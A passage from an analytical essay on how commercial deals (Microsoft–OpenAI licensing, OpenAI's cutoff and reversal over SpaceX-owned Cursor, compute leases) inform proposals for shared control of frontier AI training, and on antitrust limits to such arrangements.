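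Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI covers models as well as chips. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October, it had about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights also cover the model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them.

OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return for this and other concessions, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. It also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

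The arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI is closer to a 1-of-2 rule than to shared control, because either company can use the models without getting the other's approval each time. Microsoft keeps its access until 2032, which protects it if OpenAI gets far ahead. But that access doesn't let Microsoft stop OpenAI from training a dangerous model.

One term of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI does limit Microsoft. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to compute thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The thresholds resemble the limits on training runs in shared-control proposals. But Microsoft has its own data centres, so OpenAI would probably have to discover a violation and then enforce the limit through the contract.

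OpenAI and Microsoft also had to decide who could declare that AGI had arrived. Under their October agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until that declaration, which gave OpenAI a reason to make it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Willison describes an earlier definition based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The October agreement instead required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

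Members of a shared-control agreement would face the same problem if a rule depended on a model being "dangerous" or on AI systems doing research by themselves. They could also appoint a panel, but they would have to agree on its members and give it enough access to decide quickly. Without that access, the developer making the claim would know much more than the panel judging it.

Only six months later, in April 2026, Microsoft announced an amended agreement that kept its licence until 2032 but made it non-exclusive. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud.

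Both companies accepted the change and kept working together, though someone studying how long such agreements last could count this one as a failure after six months. An arrangement may end because one side cheated, because it served its purpose or because the members found better terms, and its lifespan alone doesn't show which.

Bargaining between OpenAI and Microsoft wasn't always friendly. Jing says OpenAI threatened antitrust action over requirements to spend money on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could use the courts to pressure a partner it still depended on, whereas a state that wanted to change a compute agreement might have to threaten to leave it.

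Two closely connected companies needed new terms after six months, so rival states probably couldn't write rules for chips that would still suit them years later.

### What if a rival buys your customer?

In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding-tool company that OpenAI had supplied with models for nearly four years. The change of owner meant that OpenAI now had to trust a competitor to follow its terms.

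OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would use its technology within its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. According to OpenAI, Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

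The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to provide any future models during that period. Cursor could therefore keep serving its customers until the notice ran out, but only with models that would gradually fall behind.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement gives the tool access to OpenAI's more advanced Astra models and includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs.

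OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect the value of a company that cost it $60 billion. If OpenAI threatened to leave in order to get better protections, the threat seems to have worked. If it backed down because leaving would hurt it too much, its rivals may take the next threat less seriously. The two explanations have opposite implications for a kill switch, and the public terms don't show which is right.

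One member of a shared-control arrangement could also gain sole control by buying another. Suppose A, B and C each have one key, and the rule is that every job needs two. If C buys B, C has two keys and can approve any job alone without breaking the rule.

The members could agree that B's key would expire if anyone bought B, which would leave A and C with one key each. If both keys were still needed, each could block everything the other did, and if one were enough, neither could restrain the other. The members should choose between these rules before they hand out the keys, because otherwise A and C would have to choose just when C had become much more powerful.

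### The law is harder on sharing than on cutting off

In the United States, the main obstacle to companies sharing control is the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge many others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

A joint data centre might lower costs without limiting what each company could make. A mutual veto over training would be much harder to defend. Even if the companies argued that the veto prevents a catastrophe, a court would still have to consider whether it also protected their profits.

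The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, one of the partial safe harbours mentioned earlier, gives some joint ventures lighter antitrust treatment. Holland & Knight also warn about trade secrets, export controls, duties to shareholders and who would be liable if something went wrong. Export controls would matter especially if a member were foreign.

When the companies try to reassure one another, they can worsen their legal position. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that an OpenAI executive publicly described several weeks of cooperation on safety among the three companies. Such statements make it easier for rivals to believe in each other's restraint, but plaintiffs can also use them. According to Stan, the September lawsuit against the AI companies relies on their public statements.

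A company that cuts off a rival on its own may face less legal risk than one that agrees to share control. Jing explains that a monopolist can sometimes break the law by ending a profitable arrangement with a competitor. The Supreme Court narrowed this rule in 2004, and a plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for reasons that make sense only as an attempt to harm competition.

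If SpaceX stopped renting compute to Anthropic after giving proper notice, Anthropic would probably struggle to win an antitrust case. Anthropic has three other large suppliers, so it would be hard to show that SpaceX had a monopoly over compute. Anthropic could sue more easily if SpaceX broke the contract by cutting it off without notice.

A member has more legal protection if the other two combine against it. If A and B agreed to refuse compute to C, C could challenge the agreement under the Sherman Act because A and B are competitors, even if neither was a monopolist. C might lose, but A and B would have to defend their decision in court.

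If lawmakers allowed shared control by giving the companies a broad exemption from antitrust law, the exemption might also protect A and B if they used the agreement to expel C. A narrower exemption could let the members enforce safety limits while leaving an excluded member free to sue.

### How much can a lease tell us about a race?

These arrangements have not yet faced the kind of pressure that worries designers of shared control. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could simply give notice to end their leases until 2027, so the fact that the leases were still in force in December 2026 is weak evidence of stability. The Cursor dispute was a better test, but OpenAI was deciding whether to supply a coding tool, not whether to let a rival control its most powerful model.

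SpaceX will earn about $37 billion a year from Anthropic once all the capacity is available. Suppose winning the race to AGI would be worth $2 trillion to SpaceX. If using the chips itself for a year raised its chance of winning by about two percentage points, that would be worth more than the year's rent, ignoring other costs. SpaceX may doubt the chips would help that much today, but that could change once AI systems do most of the research.

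Problems in these low-stakes cases are probably better evidence than successes. If companies need an outside panel to decide whether AGI has arrived when only money is at stake, they are unlikely to find the question easier when their survival is at stake. But a settlement over a coding tool doesn't show that the same companies would settle if one of them were a month from a decisive lead.

Higher stakes could also make cooperation easier in some ways. OpenAI and SpaceX had little reason to build secure hardware to enforce their contract, because a court could probably deal with most violations. Developers who feared a catastrophe might spend much more on inspections and secure hardware, and might be more reluctant to start a race by leaving the agreement.

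The evidence is weakest for states, which have no court to enforce their agreements. If the United States hosted compute that China relied on, a promise of 90 days' notice before cutting off access would give China little protection unless it could retaliate or fall back on chips and weights at home.
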